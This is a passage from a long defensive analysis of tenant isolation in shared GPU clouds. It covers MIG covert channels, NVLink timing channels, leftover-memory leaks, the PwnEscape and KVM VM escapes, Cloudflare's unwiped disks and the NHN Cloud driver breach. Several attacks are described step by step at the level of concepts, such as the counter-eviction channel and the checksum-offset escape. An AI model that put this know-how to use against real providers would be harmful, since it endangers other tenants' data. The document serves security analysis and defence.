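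MIG doesn't separate the last-level TLB, a small cache of recent page-table lookups that all instances share. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has co-authors from NVIDIA, treats this as a performance problem because programs in different instances slow one another down. An attacker can also use the slowdown as a signal. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, cites work that used it to build a covert channel, which lets two cooperating programs pass messages when they aren't supposed to communicate.

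*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies two more shared parts on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a Hopper data-centre GPU to an Arm processor. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, and hardware counters record how often it does. After 256 reads of the same 64 KB page, the driver moves that page into the GPU's memory. Programs in different MIG instances compete for only a few hundred counters.

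A program can use the counters to detect activity in another instance:

1. It reads one of its own pages 254 times, then waits.
2. If the neighbour touches enough other pages in the meantime, the hardware takes the counter away and gives it to one of those.
3. The program reads its page twice more. If the page doesn't move, the neighbour was active.

Cooperating programs in two instances used this method to send about 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors. It also let an attacker identify which of ten GPU programs a neighbour was running with 94% accuracy, as long as that program used ordinary system memory.

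The other leak is in the driver, which the two tenants' containers share. When the driver is busy with one tenant's requests, it takes longer to move the other's pages. The researchers used these delays to tell language models and other GPU programs apart with roughly 90% accuracy or better. They could also estimate how much text a model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The delays even revealed some of a tenant's CPU activity when that tenant wasn't using the GPU.

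None of these attacks recovered a prompt or a model's weights. Knowing which model a competitor runs and how long its prompts are may be useful, but it reveals far less than the prompts themselves would. The covert channels can carry any data, but only if the attacker already has a program running on the victim's side, for instance in a malicious software package. At 8,500 bits a second, sending a password would take a fraction of a second, while sending a one-gigabyte model would take about 11 days.

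NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The first reason is fair for spying, but the second doesn't apply because, as the researchers replied, their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. Tenants on the GH200 can't use NVIDIA's vGPU, which would give each of them a separate driver, because it doesn't support Arm platforms. The researchers therefore regard a MIG instance inside a container as the strongest separation available for sharing that GPU.

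Defences can themselves leak information. Newer memory can pause a heavily used bank to refresh it, a feature called refresh management. The GPUThor team lists it as a possible hardware defence against Rowhammer, but several of the PAGE404 researchers and others had already built side-channel attacks on this feature in GPU memory, described in *Not so Refreshing* (2025).

### Links between GPUs

Tenants who each have their own GPU may still share the links between those GPUs. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) describes two cooperating programs on separate Tesla V100s joined by NVLink. One program made the link busy to send a 1 and left it quiet to send a 0. The other timed its own transfers, which took about 68,000 clock cycles on a busy link and 28,000 on a quiet one. The programs passed a short text message this way, and neither needed special privileges.

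*NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2025) measured similar delays on the first two generations of NVLink. The delays became consistent once the competing transfer was larger than 256 bytes, and they varied with how the GPUs were connected. Both studies used older generations of NVLink than current AI servers do, so the exact timings won't carry over, but contention is hard to avoid on any shared link. If NVIDIA is right that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the attack has no target, but whether they share it depends on each provider. A provider that rents out a server's eight GPUs separately has to make sure the links between tenants are off.

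### Data left behind by the last program

A GPU program can also leave data in memory that the next program can read. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, tested this in local memory, a small, fast working area on the GPU chip. One program repeatedly filled local memory with known values, and another repeatedly saved the contents of local memory it had never written to. On GPUs that didn't clear the memory between programs, the second program picked up the first one's data. The researchers used this to read a language model's replies to another user.

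LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers didn't find it on GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, including between virtual machines, but LeftoverLocals itself is mostly of historical interest for clouds built on NVIDIA hardware. The Cloudflare leak of 2026 is more relevant to these clouds, because the software that runs a model can reuse uncleared memory on any maker's GPU.

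### Renting a whole GPU

A customer who rents a whole data-centre GPU doesn't share it with other customers, so attacks between MIG instances or time-sliced programs don't apply. The attack on NVLink applies only if the provider splits a server's GPUs between tenants and leaves them linked. The driver delays could remain if tenants' containers share a host. Nazaraliyev and colleagues think this could happen on machines with several GH200s.

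Whether Rowhammer works depends on the card. GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, which uses HBM, and GPUThor produced none on four other data-centre cards, the A10, L4, L40 and A30. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the GPUThor team hammered only 1 GB of memory on each card, and the A6000 also looked fairly resistant until researchers found better patterns. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would still allow a takeover on an A100, because its error correction is no stronger. The Next Web treats the vulnerability of the server GPUs used to train AI models as an open question, and nobody has yet shown a way to cause the flips on them.

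On workstation cards where Rowhammer flips bits, renting a whole GPU gives less protection than it seems to. Several of the attacks in the table don't require another tenant on the GPU, because the attacker corrupts their own page tables and then takes over the host. If eight tenants each have an A6000 and a container on the same host, one of them could use Rowhammer to reach the other seven, even with the toolkit fully patched. The result is different if each tenant has a VM. In GPUThor's tests on rented cards, the attack gained root on VMs that the team already controlled, and the paper reports no effect on other customers.

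## Do virtual machines and sandboxed containers hold better?

In GPUThor's tests, the VM held even after the attacker had taken over everything inside it. Researchers who break containers tend to recommend this kind of second barrier. When Wiz published the details of CVE-2024-0132, it told designers of shared services to "assume a vulnerability" and to put at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, between tenants. Even if VMs sometimes fail too, an attacker who has to break out of both a container and a VM should succeed much less often than one who only has to break out of a container.

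This reasoning does not hold if both barriers fail for the same reason or if an attacker can bypass the second. It is also weaker if VMs fail nearly as often as containers. Events in 2026 provided some evidence on each of these points.

### Wiz's PEACH framework

Wiz's advice comes from PEACH, a framework it published in 2022 for reviewing how a cloud service separates its customers. The reviewer starts with what a customer can do. A service that accepts only simple requests gives an attacker few openings, while one that runs customers' code gives a great many and needs a stronger boundary. The reviewer then considers the type of boundary (a VM, a container, or just a check in the service's own code) and how well the provider has hardened it. The name stands for five kinds of hardening:

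- **Privilege:** tenants and hosts get only the permissions they need. DigitalOcean's hosts held credentials for a whole cluster.
- **Encryption:** the provider encrypts each tenant's data with a separate key, so leaked data is useless to anyone else.
- **Authentication:** each tenant has its own key or certificate for dealing with the control plane. At Replicate, one password opened the queue that served every customer.
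- **Connectivity:** machines can't reach one another unless the provider has allowed it. A training job at SAP could reach Tiller.
- **Hygiene:** the provider clears away leftover secrets, tools and logs that would help an intruder.

Most of the framework is therefore about what an attacker finds after getting past the boundary, which is where DigitalOcean failed.

### GPU passthrough, Kata Containers and gVisor

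With GPU passthrough, an attacker who escapes a container is still inside the tenant's own VM. A customer usually has root there already, so the escape gains them nothing, and they would have to break the hypervisor to reach another tenant. On a typical Linux cloud, that requires a flaw in KVM, in the program that simulates the VM's disks and network cards, or in the host kernel code that handles the VM's traffic.

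Passthrough also makes the GPU part of the isolation boundary. A GPU can read and write the machine's memory directly, and with passthrough the tenant's driver controls the GPU, so the host relies on the IOMMU to confine it to the VM's memory. The provider has to reset the GPU between customers.

Kata Containers, an open-source project, brings the same idea to container services. The customer submits a pod as usual, but Kata replaces runc and starts a small VM for each pod. A helper program inside the VM then sets up the containers. If the pod needs a GPU, the VM can get one by passthrough and run the driver itself.

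Kata has had serious flaws too. One, with a severity score of 9.4, let a program in a container overwrite files in the VM's system image and become root in the VM. But according to Edera's *CVE-2026-24834*, it doesn't let an attacker cross the hypervisor to the host or other customers' VMs. Edera sells competing isolation software and uses the flaw to criticize Kata's design, so it had no reason to play down the damage.

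Unit 42 describes Google's gVisor as a specialized guest kernel for running containers. gVisor is an ordinary program that intercepts a container's system calls (its requests to the kernel) and handles most of them itself, so the container has little direct contact with the host's kernel. But gVisor can't operate a GPU itself, because that requires NVIDIA's driver. Instead, it checks each GPU request against a list of permitted types and relays the permitted ones to the driver on the host. The list keeps tenants from reaching parts of the driver that AI programs don't need, but a tenant can still exploit a flaw in how the driver handles a permitted request.

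| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata Containers with passthrough | Tenant's own VM with passthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What answers system calls | The host's kernel | Mostly gVisor | The small VM's kernel | The VM's kernel |
| Where NVIDIA's driver runs | The host | The host | The small VM | The VM |
| Where a toolkit escape leads | The host | The host's files, at least | The small VM | The VM |

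CVE-2024-0132 exposed the host's files even under gVisor, because the toolkit mounts files from the host, outside the sandbox. But according to Wiz, the last step of the attack, which uses Docker's socket, might not work under gVisor on some Linux distributions without changes to the exploit.

This limit would not have helped a provider like DigitalOcean, where the attack needed only to read credentials from the host's files. gVisor defends well against flaws in the rest of the host's kernel, but in a GPU cloud, adding it to an ordinary container doesn't protect tenants from flaws in the toolkit and the GPU driver.

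### How often a shared kernel fails

Attackers can also escape a container through Linux kernel flaws unrelated to GPUs. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists four such flaws from 2026, called Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Dirty Decrypt and PinTheft. Working attack code for at least the first three is public. Real attacks using Copy Fail had already been reported by 30 April, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026).

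Copy Fail is especially bad for shared hosts. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, in the page cache. A 2017 performance change let a program write to the cached copy of a file that it was only allowed to read. The security company Xint points out that containers on one host share the page cache. If two tenants' images have an identical layer, both containers use the same cached files from that layer. One tenant could then alter a program that another tenant runs, without changing anything on the disk. GPU customers often build on the same public images from NVIDIA, so identical layers are probably common on shared GPU hosts. Xint also describes a way to use the flaw to get root on the host. Tenants in separate VMs have separate kernels and page caches, so neither attack would reach from one tenant to another.

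*Dirty Frag*, written by a sandbox vendor, tests one of the other flaws in a Docker container and a Firecracker VM. In the container, an unprivileged user became root in under two seconds and could read host files. In the VM, the attacker started with more permissions, but the attack didn't reach the host. The vendor had an interest in this result, but it is expected because the flaw compromises whichever kernel the attacker's program runs on.

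In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which AI agents found and confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine become root. The run cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at about $1,280 per flaw and adds that OpenAI hasn't released the model.

Many of these flaws probably can't be exploited from inside a container, because containers usually block some system calls and a host may not have loaded the faulty part of the kernel. But if even one in twenty could be, attackers would have 47 ways to escape a container. OpenAI's agents also wrote patches for the flaws, so hosts that install them will be safer. Attackers can study the same patches to learn how to attack hosts that haven't installed them.

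### PwnEscape

The clearest recent failure of a VM boundary came from a prize challenge. Vercel, a web-hosting company, sells Sandbox, which runs each customer's code in its own Firecracker VM. On 18 August 2026 it offered prizes totalling $1 million to researchers who could break the isolation. A critical finding was worth $25,000 to $50,000, according to Techzine. Vercel refused to pay for flaws found only by analysing code, because it wanted "to see the boundary break".

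Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai and colleagues found the basis of the attack within three days. The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, is in the Linux kernel's networking code, and its nickname is PwnEscape. It involves checksums, numbers that let the receiver of a packet detect damage. To save work, Linux can pass a packet along with its checksum unfinished, attaching a note of where to start the calculation and where to write the result. The attack goes as follows, according to Yibelo, in *PwnEscape*:

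1. The VM sends the host a packet with an unfinished checksum. The attacker controls the VM and therefore the note.
2. The host checks that the position in the note is far enough into the packet. At this point the packet still has its outer network headers, and the host counts those too.
3. The host strips or skips the outer headers. The position in the note can now fall inside the packet's IPv4 header, which holds details such as its length and addresses.
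4. The host finishes the checksum and writes it there, which alters a header that it has already checked.

As with the check-then-use flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit, the check no longer applied by the time the host acted on it.

Vercel confirmed that each packet the VM sent on its live service could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory, for as long as the attacker kept sending, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The small amount per packet isn't much protection, because 32 bytes is the size of a common type of encryption key and about 31,000 packets would leak a megabyte. But an attacker also needs the leaked memory to contain something useful. Vercel says that none of the reports it received showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

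Yibelo took the attack further only on pwn.ai's own laboratory machines, which matched Vercel's configuration. Two packets could crash a host and every sandbox on it, and the flaw could also give an attacker administrator control. *Firecracker VM Escape*, Yibelo's November follow-up, describes getting root on a host from inside a Firecracker VM. The attacker searches the host's memory for the Firecracker process that manages the VM, then changes the saved state of one of its threads so that the thread runs a command the attacker chooses. This shows that the flaw can defeat the whole boundary, but not that anyone has done so on a live cloud. The Hacker News reported no real attacks as of mid-October.

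The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as their main tool for reasoning about the kernel's source code. They chose the question, challenged the model's findings and tested the promising ones on real machines. With the model's help, the small team took only three days to find the starting point for a critical flaw, which matters for estimates of how rare such flaws are.

The attack didn't involve a GPU, but GPU passthrough wouldn't have prevented it, because the attack goes through the VM's network connection. Vercel warns that a flaw in this part of Linux puts shared infrastructure in general at risk, since almost every large cloud relies on the same kernel layer to separate customers. A provider that also gives each VM its own physical network card may be less exposed, because that card's traffic bypasses most of the host's networking code.

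### Flaws in the hypervisor itself

Unlike PwnEscape, some of the flaws researchers found in 2026 were in the hypervisor itself. Google's kvmCTF programme rewards researchers who break out of a VM in a lab that Google provides. It paid $250,000 for one escape from KVM, according to *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. The flaw behind it, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), had gone unnoticed in the kernel for 16 years. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* describes it as the first such attack to work on both Intel and AMD processors, and warns that it could take down every tenant's VM on a host.

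A second KVM escape, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), could give an attacker control of the host's kernel and access to other tenants' memory. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* explains that the escape requires nested virtualization, which lets customers run VMs inside their own. Januscape appears to require it too. Most customers who rent a GPU to train or run models don't need nested virtualization, so a GPU cloud can usually turn it off, which would close a complicated part of KVM to attackers.

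### Leftover data on Cloudflare's disks

A VM also can't protect data that the provider mishandles outside it. Cloudflare Containers runs each customer's container in a separate Firecracker VM, but Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that customers could read data that earlier workloads had left on its disks. Researchers at the security firm Accomplish found the flaw and reported it through Cloudflare's bug bounty.

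A single setting caused the leak, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's account. Containers received disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks from a pool that many customers shared. When Cloudflare deleted a container, its blocks went back into the pool. Linux normally wipes a block before reusing it, but Cloudflare had configured the pool to skip this step. The researchers wrote four kilobytes into unused space, received a recycled block, and read the whole block back. The other 60 kilobytes still contained the previous container's data.

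An attacker couldn't choose whose data they got or reach a disk in use, but leftover data was easy to find. The researchers reported finding it in 18 of 24 attempts and on 20 of 22 physical machines. The recovered blocks contained complete databases and, according to the researchers, browser profiles and files of credentials. Their scripts printed only counts and format checks, so the researchers could show that other customers' data was there without reading it.

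After turning wiping back on, Cloudflare still had to replace running containers' disks and clear its caches, because both still held old blocks. It had deployed the new setting by 7 September but didn't finish this work until 19 September, according to Antipov (2026), in *Cloudflare отдавала контейнерам чужие данные с диска. Причиной стала одна настройка*. Cloudflare searched its records of disk activity and found only its own tests and those of Accomplish, but it hasn't said how far back the records go or when it introduced the setting that disabled wiping.

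Antipov rightly classes this as a storage flaw, not a container escape. No one broke the hypervisor, and a stronger one wouldn't have helped. GPU servers often have large local disks for training data and saved models, so a GPU cloud that reuses those disks without wiping them could have the same problem. If the provider gave each tenant's disk a separate encryption key, as PEACH recommends, the next tenant would find only unreadable data.

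### When the host is hostile

An ordinary VM protects the host from the tenant, but anyone who controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every VM on the machine. That could be a dishonest employee, an attacker using a flaw like PwnEscape, or intruders like those who put malware on hypervisors at the South Korean provider NHN Cloud.

Confidential computing is meant to protect tenants even then. The server's processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. NVIDIA introduced a matching mode for GPUs with the H100. The VM and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt the data passing between them. The GPU decrypts it inside its own package, where the hardware blocks the host from reading the protected memory.

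The customer needs proof that these protections are switched on. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed statement of which chip, firmware and settings are in use. The customer should check both before sending any data or passwords. Otherwise, a dishonest host could supply an ordinary machine and claim it was confidential.

If Vercel's customers had been in confidential VMs, an attacker using PwnEscape shouldn't have been able to read their protected memory. The attacker could still have crashed the host or read other data on it, such as network traffic that customers hadn't encrypted. Memory encryption doesn't cover disks, so Cloudflare's customers would have needed disk encryption as well. It also doesn't separate tenants whose containers run in the same confidential VM.

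The best-known attack on this protection is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to work out secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. With such a key, a provider could convince a customer that an unprotected machine was confidential. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection.

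The attack requires physical access to the server, which AMD and Intel do not claim their products defend against. Confidential computing therefore protects more reliably against intruders who come in over the network than against a provider determined to cheat. It is still useful to customers who trust a small provider's honesty but doubt its security.

The slowdown is small for many AI tasks. In a 2024 benchmark of language models on NVIDIA's H100 generation, the company Phala Network measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, so programs that transfer data constantly will slow down more. Providers also need suitable processors and firmware, and customers have to set up the attestation checks.

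### Are VM escapes really rarer?

Researchers published at least three ways to escape Linux VMs in 2026. In the same year, OpenAI's agents alone found 948 ways to become root on a shared kernel. This comparison overstates the advantage of VMs, because the agents were looking for ways to become root, and nobody has published an equally large search for VM escapes. Januscape was in the kernel for 16 years, which could mean that VM escape flaws are rare or that too few people had looked for them.

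Prices are a little more informative. Google offered $250,000 for an escape from KVM, while OpenAI spent about $1,280 per kernel flaw. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a reward and the second is a cost, and a cheap flaw can still earn a large reward, as PwnEscape's three days suggest. But Vercel's challenge offered up to $50,000 for a critical finding and ended with only one. Wiz's container escape worked at more than ten providers when Wiz tried it on live services.

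The design of VMs is another reason to expect fewer escapes. A program in an ordinary container can make hundreds of system calls to the host's kernel, and any of them may contain a flaw. A VM sends the host a much narrower range of requests, mainly through its simulated devices. An attacker in a separate VM who exploits a flaw like Copy Fail or Dirty Frag, which can endanger every tenant on a shared host, gains only root on that VM's own kernel.

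The advice to use VMs therefore remains sound after the failures of 2026, but providers can easily overestimate the protection VMs give. Only the hypervisor and the host code behind it contain a tenant who has root in a rented VM. This barrier is stronger than a container, but an attacker may still need only one flaw to get through it, and Wiz's aim is to require two. A managed service comes closer to that aim if it runs each customer's container in a separate VM and gives the customer no root access to the VM's kernel, because an attacker then needs one flaw to escape the container and another to escape the VM. Azure, which probably had a VM behind each container, withstood the toolkit flaw, though not every other attack.

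VM hosts are also harder to patch in a GPU cloud than in an ordinary one. After a flaw like PwnEscape, the provider has to update the host's kernel, which usually means restarting the host. Clouds can often move ordinary VMs to another machine while they run, but this rarely works for a VM with a passed-through GPU. The provider therefore has to interrupt its customers' work, perhaps weeks into a training run. A small provider that delays the restart to avoid complaints leaves its customers exposed to a publicly known flaw.

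## GPU driver flaws and the NHN Cloud breach

On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that attackers had broken into its data centre in Gwangju and installed malware. It said they had exploited a weakness in NVIDIA's GPU driver. Until then, researchers had carried out the known container escapes on shared GPU services, mostly against their own accounts. Two days after the announcement, NHN Payco, a payment company in the same group, disclosed that intruders had taken data on about 5.7 million people, almost certainly in the same attack.

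NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, the online retailer Coupang and government bodies. Its Gwangju site is South Korea's National AI Data Center, which has run AI work for about 200 institutions and businesses since October 2023. The site has NVIDIA H100 GPUs and Korean-made AI chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Securing GPUs to Operations... A Platform for Enhanced Efficiency*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* that NHN installed NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs there in August.

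### From the first attempt to the disclosure

Most of what is public comes from a notice on NHN Cloud's website and press reports about it. 이 (2026) reports in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중* that the attackers used a GPU driver flaw to get into a container in Gwangju. NHN then found that some customers' virtual servers, running on a compromised hypervisor, had communicated with outside machines. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) adds that NHN found malicious code on some of its hypervisors.

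| Korean time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November, about 5:25 a.m. | First recorded attempt to break in |
| 4 December | A flood of hostile traffic disrupts NHN Cloud's Pyeongchon region, an attack that NHN hasn't linked to the breach |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud confirms the breach internally or to the press (reports don't say which) |
| 5 December, about 2 to 6 p.m. | Personal data leaves Payco's systems |
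| 6 December | NHN Cloud publishes its notice |
| 6 December, about 4 p.m. | Payco notices its leak |
| 7 December, 9 a.m. | NHN Cloud restores access to its programming interface in all regions |
| 8 December | Payco announces the leak |

The entry for 29 November records an attempt, and NHN was still trying to determine when the attackers succeeded, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). The attackers may have controlled a hypervisor for most of a week or for much less.

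NHN blocked the two outside addresses involved, isolated the machines the attackers had passed through, and revoked access rights it thought they had stolen. It also shut off the API of a management tool the attackers had compromised. It reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers individually.

### The leak at Payco

Payco's announcement is the best evidence of what the attackers took. 김 (2026) reports in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출* that the attackers got in through an infrastructure service that Payco uses. They exploited a software flaw to gain administrator rights, then installed malware in the part of the service that manages servers.

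Payco did not say who runs that service, but it dates the start of the attack to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, the same time NHN Cloud gives for the first attempt on its own systems. The two companies belong to the same group and describe the attack similarly, so these were very probably the same intrusion.

The attackers took data on about 360,000 merchants as well as the 5.7 million users. Names, addresses, telephone numbers and bank account numbers were encrypted, but dates of birth, sex, nationality and an identifier that Korean companies use to recognise the same person across services were not. For some users, the attackers also got encrypted national registration numbers and images of identity documents, along with unencrypted details of where they worked and where their money came from. Payco says passwords and card details did not leak.

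Encryption may have prevented much of the harm. The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026) reports Payco's assurance that the attackers didn't get the decryption keys. How far to trust that assurance depends on where Payco kept the keys. A program that decrypts data itself must have the key in memory, and attackers on the hypervisor could have read that memory. The assurance is much stronger if a separate system held the keys and did the decrypting.

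NHN Cloud said in its notice that it hadn't confirmed any leak of personal information. Newspapers repeated this on 7 December, by which time Payco had known of its own leak since the previous afternoon. *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026) still repeated it on the day of Payco's announcement. NHN may have believed the statement when it made it, but it meant only that the company hadn't found a leak yet, so it gives NHN Cloud's other customers little assurance.

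Reports also differ on how much of those customers' content the attackers saw. Faisal writes that, according to NHN, the content of services on the affected servers "had been exposed". 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), a Chinese report on the same notice, says only that the content was at risk of exposure. 이's article mentions only the traces of outside communication. The Chinese version is probably the most accurate, because attackers who controlled a hypervisor could have read whatever was on its VMs, but the traffic doesn't show what they copied.

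NHN asked customers to search their network records for the two addresses. KBY Technologies points out that a match doesn't prove theft, and that finding no match doesn't rule it out because the attackers may have used other machines. NHN hasn't said how many customers the breach affected. The 5.7 million figure refers to the users of one customer.

### How a program in a container attacks the driver

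NHN's notice contains no technical description of the flaw, but driver flaws of this type generally work in the same way.

An AI program needs NVIDIA's driver to set up its work on the GPU. It calls one of NVIDIA's libraries, which sends requests to the part of the driver that runs in the host's kernel, for instance to reserve memory or to share a buffer between two processes. The requests go through the GPU's device files, which the toolkit has deliberately placed in the container.

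Each request includes data from the program, such as sizes, addresses and references to earlier requests. The driver must check all of it, because a hostile program can put anything there. For example, a program might submit a list of 10,000 entries but give its length as 10. If the driver allocates kernel memory for 10 entries and then copies the whole list, the rest overwrites adjacent memory. Timing mistakes can be just as dangerous. One thread may tell the driver to discard an object while another thread is still using it, and the attacker can then fill the freed memory with their own data.

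Either mistake can let an attacker change the kernel's records, including the one that holds the privileges of the attacker's own process. Changing that record can turn an ordinary user into root on the host. The container's isolation doesn't prevent this, because the kernel enforces it. Linux can block certain system calls from a container, but GPU programs need the call that carries these requests, and the standard filter can't inspect the data the call points to. Palmiotti and Lovejoy had already used a driver flaw to take over a host in Azure, which showed that such an attack works on a live service.

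Attackers could exploit the toolkit flaws only while a container was starting, and usually needed a specially built image. They can exploit a driver flaw for as long as a program can use the GPU. They can also do this from an honest customer's container after breaking into it with, for example, a stolen password or a malicious software package. Switching the toolkit to CDI doesn't protect against driver flaws, because programs send the driver the same requests however the device files got into the container.

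NHN says that the attackers used a driver flaw to get into a container, which is puzzling because attackers normally use such a flaw to get out of one. To send requests to the driver, they almost certainly had to be running a program on a machine with a GPU already. Perhaps they had rented a container or taken over a customer's, and then used the flaw to reach containers that NHN ran for its own purposes. This would fit the Chinese report, which describes an "internal" container environment. The notice may also just have been loosely worded. If the attackers began as customers, this was cross-tenant access in the full sense, and any paying customer might have been able to do the same.

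### The missing step to the hypervisor

NHN hasn't explained how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. Antipov and 东方财富网 describe the move as a simple progression. KBY Technologies is more careful. It cites the trade publication Cyber Press, whose source did not confirm that the attackers had crossed an isolation boundary.

The attackers may not have needed a second flaw to reach customers' VMs. KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so one physical server can run VMs and ordinary containers under the same kernel. If NHN's GPU containers ran on servers like this, an attacker who took over the kernel through the driver would also have controlled the hypervisor and every VM on the machine. VMs normally isolate customers more strongly than containers do, but that would not have protected them from an attack through a container on the same server.

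If the containers ran inside VMs, the attackers also had to get past the VM boundary. Researchers have found several ways to do that through Linux, and NVIDIA's software can provide another. When a provider uses vGPU to divide a GPU between VMs, the Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host and handles requests from all of them. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a flaw in this manager that NVIDIA disclosed in August 2025. A malicious VM could make the manager write past the end of a buffer, which might let the attacker run code there. Nothing connects this flaw to NHN, but it shows that a tenant inside a VM can sometimes still reach NVIDIA's software on the host. GPU passthrough avoids this particular risk.

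The attackers could also have bypassed the boundary, as Wiz's researchers did at DigitalOcean, by using credentials from the first host to command other hosts. NHN's response suggests that something like this happened at some stage. It disabled a management tool's interface because attackers had compromised it, and revoked access rights because it believed they had leaked. Payco likewise mentions administrator rights and a server-management area.

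The leak at Payco is another hint. A payment service has no obvious need for a GPU data centre, and Payco hasn't said where its servers were. If they were ordinary VMs elsewhere in NHN's cloud, the attackers must have moved from the GPU machines to the rest of NHN's systems, and a management tool would have made that much easier. This doesn't settle the order of events, because the attackers could have taken over a hypervisor first and then found the tool's credentials on it.

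The repair depends on which route the attackers took. If containers and VMs shared a kernel, NHN has to put them on separate machines. If the attackers used a management tool, NHN has to limit what a host's credentials can do, because fixing the driver alone would leave that weakness in place.

### The driver flaws of September 2026

On 30 September, two months before the first recorded attempt, NVIDIA disclosed five high-severity flaws in its GPU display driver for Linux and Windows. ThreatRoundup lists them as CVE-2026-47496, CVE-2026-47501, CVE-2026-47503, CVE-2026-47591 and CVE-2026-47597. Most could let an attacker run code and escalate privileges, which means gaining rights that a program isn't supposed to have. An attacker in a container needs such rights to escape it. GPU clouds run mainly on Linux, but neither ThreatRoundup nor Antipov separates the Linux flaws from the Windows ones.

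Nobody has established a link between these five flaws and the breach. NHN hasn't given a CVE number or a driver version, and reports can't even agree on whether the attackers used one flaw or several. (Korean nouns don't have to show the plural, which may be why.)

The timing suggests that the attackers may have used one of the September flaws, but it also fits other explanations. If they did use one, NHN had 60 days to install the fix and had not done so on at least one machine. The attackers may instead have used an older flaw on a neglected machine, as Unit 42 did in Azure with a copy of runc that was years out of date. Or they may have used a flaw that NVIDIA didn't know about, in which case prompt patching would not have kept them out. According to KBY Technologies, NHN applied security patches after the breach. If one of these fixed the flaw that the attackers used, NVIDIA knew about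 it by early December, but NHN hasn't said what it patched.

A delay of 60 days wouldn't be surprising. An administrator can usually update the toolkit without disturbing running containers, but replacing the kernel part of the driver requires stopping every program using the host's GPUs, and often restarting the machine. On a host with eight tenants, all eight have to save their work first or lose it. Flaws also appear faster than most companies can schedule such interruptions. GCVE's database lists 326 entries from NVIDIA in a recent 180-day period, although these cover all the company's products and most would not affect a GPU cloud.

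NHN has some reason to draw attention to the driver, because a flaw in a supplier's software is less embarrassing than a late update or a management tool with excessive privileges. This doesn't suggest that the company invented the flaw, since NVIDIA could contradict the claim and investigators will presumably check it. But the driver flaw may have been only the first of several failures, and NHN would be responsible for the others.

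### The record of real attacks

There seems to be no other public case of attackers demonstrably breaking the isolation between customers of a GPU cloud. Criminals and AI agents have broken into AI companies, including Fireworks and Hugging Face, but the published accounts don't involve NVIDIA's driver or toolkit. Attackers have used the Linux flaw Copy Fail, but no report describes them doing so on a GPU cloud.

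There are no confirmed attacks using the toolkit flaws either, though an attack would not be difficult. Wiz won $30,000 for its NVIDIAScape exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. It later published the exploit in full, so anyone could have copied it and tried it on a provider that was slow to update.

Official records are a poor guide to whether anyone has exploited these flaws, because "none" in such a record means only that CISA knew of no attack during the first few days. CISA's "none" for NVIDIAScape came too early to mean much, and CISA gave the Virtual GPU Manager flaw the same assessment three days after NVIDIA disclosed it. GCVE's copy of the Virtual GPU Manager entry changed again in February 2026, but CISA's assessment in it still dated from August 2025.

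Successful attacks would also be hard for anyone outside the provider to notice. A tenant can't inspect the host, and an intruder who controls the host's kernel can hide from programs running on it and delete its logs. NHN's customers could look for traffic to two addresses only because NHN had published them. A provider that never looked for breaches might also honestly report that it had had none. Payco noticed its leak about 22 hours after the data had gone, when the attackers' first attempt was already a week old.

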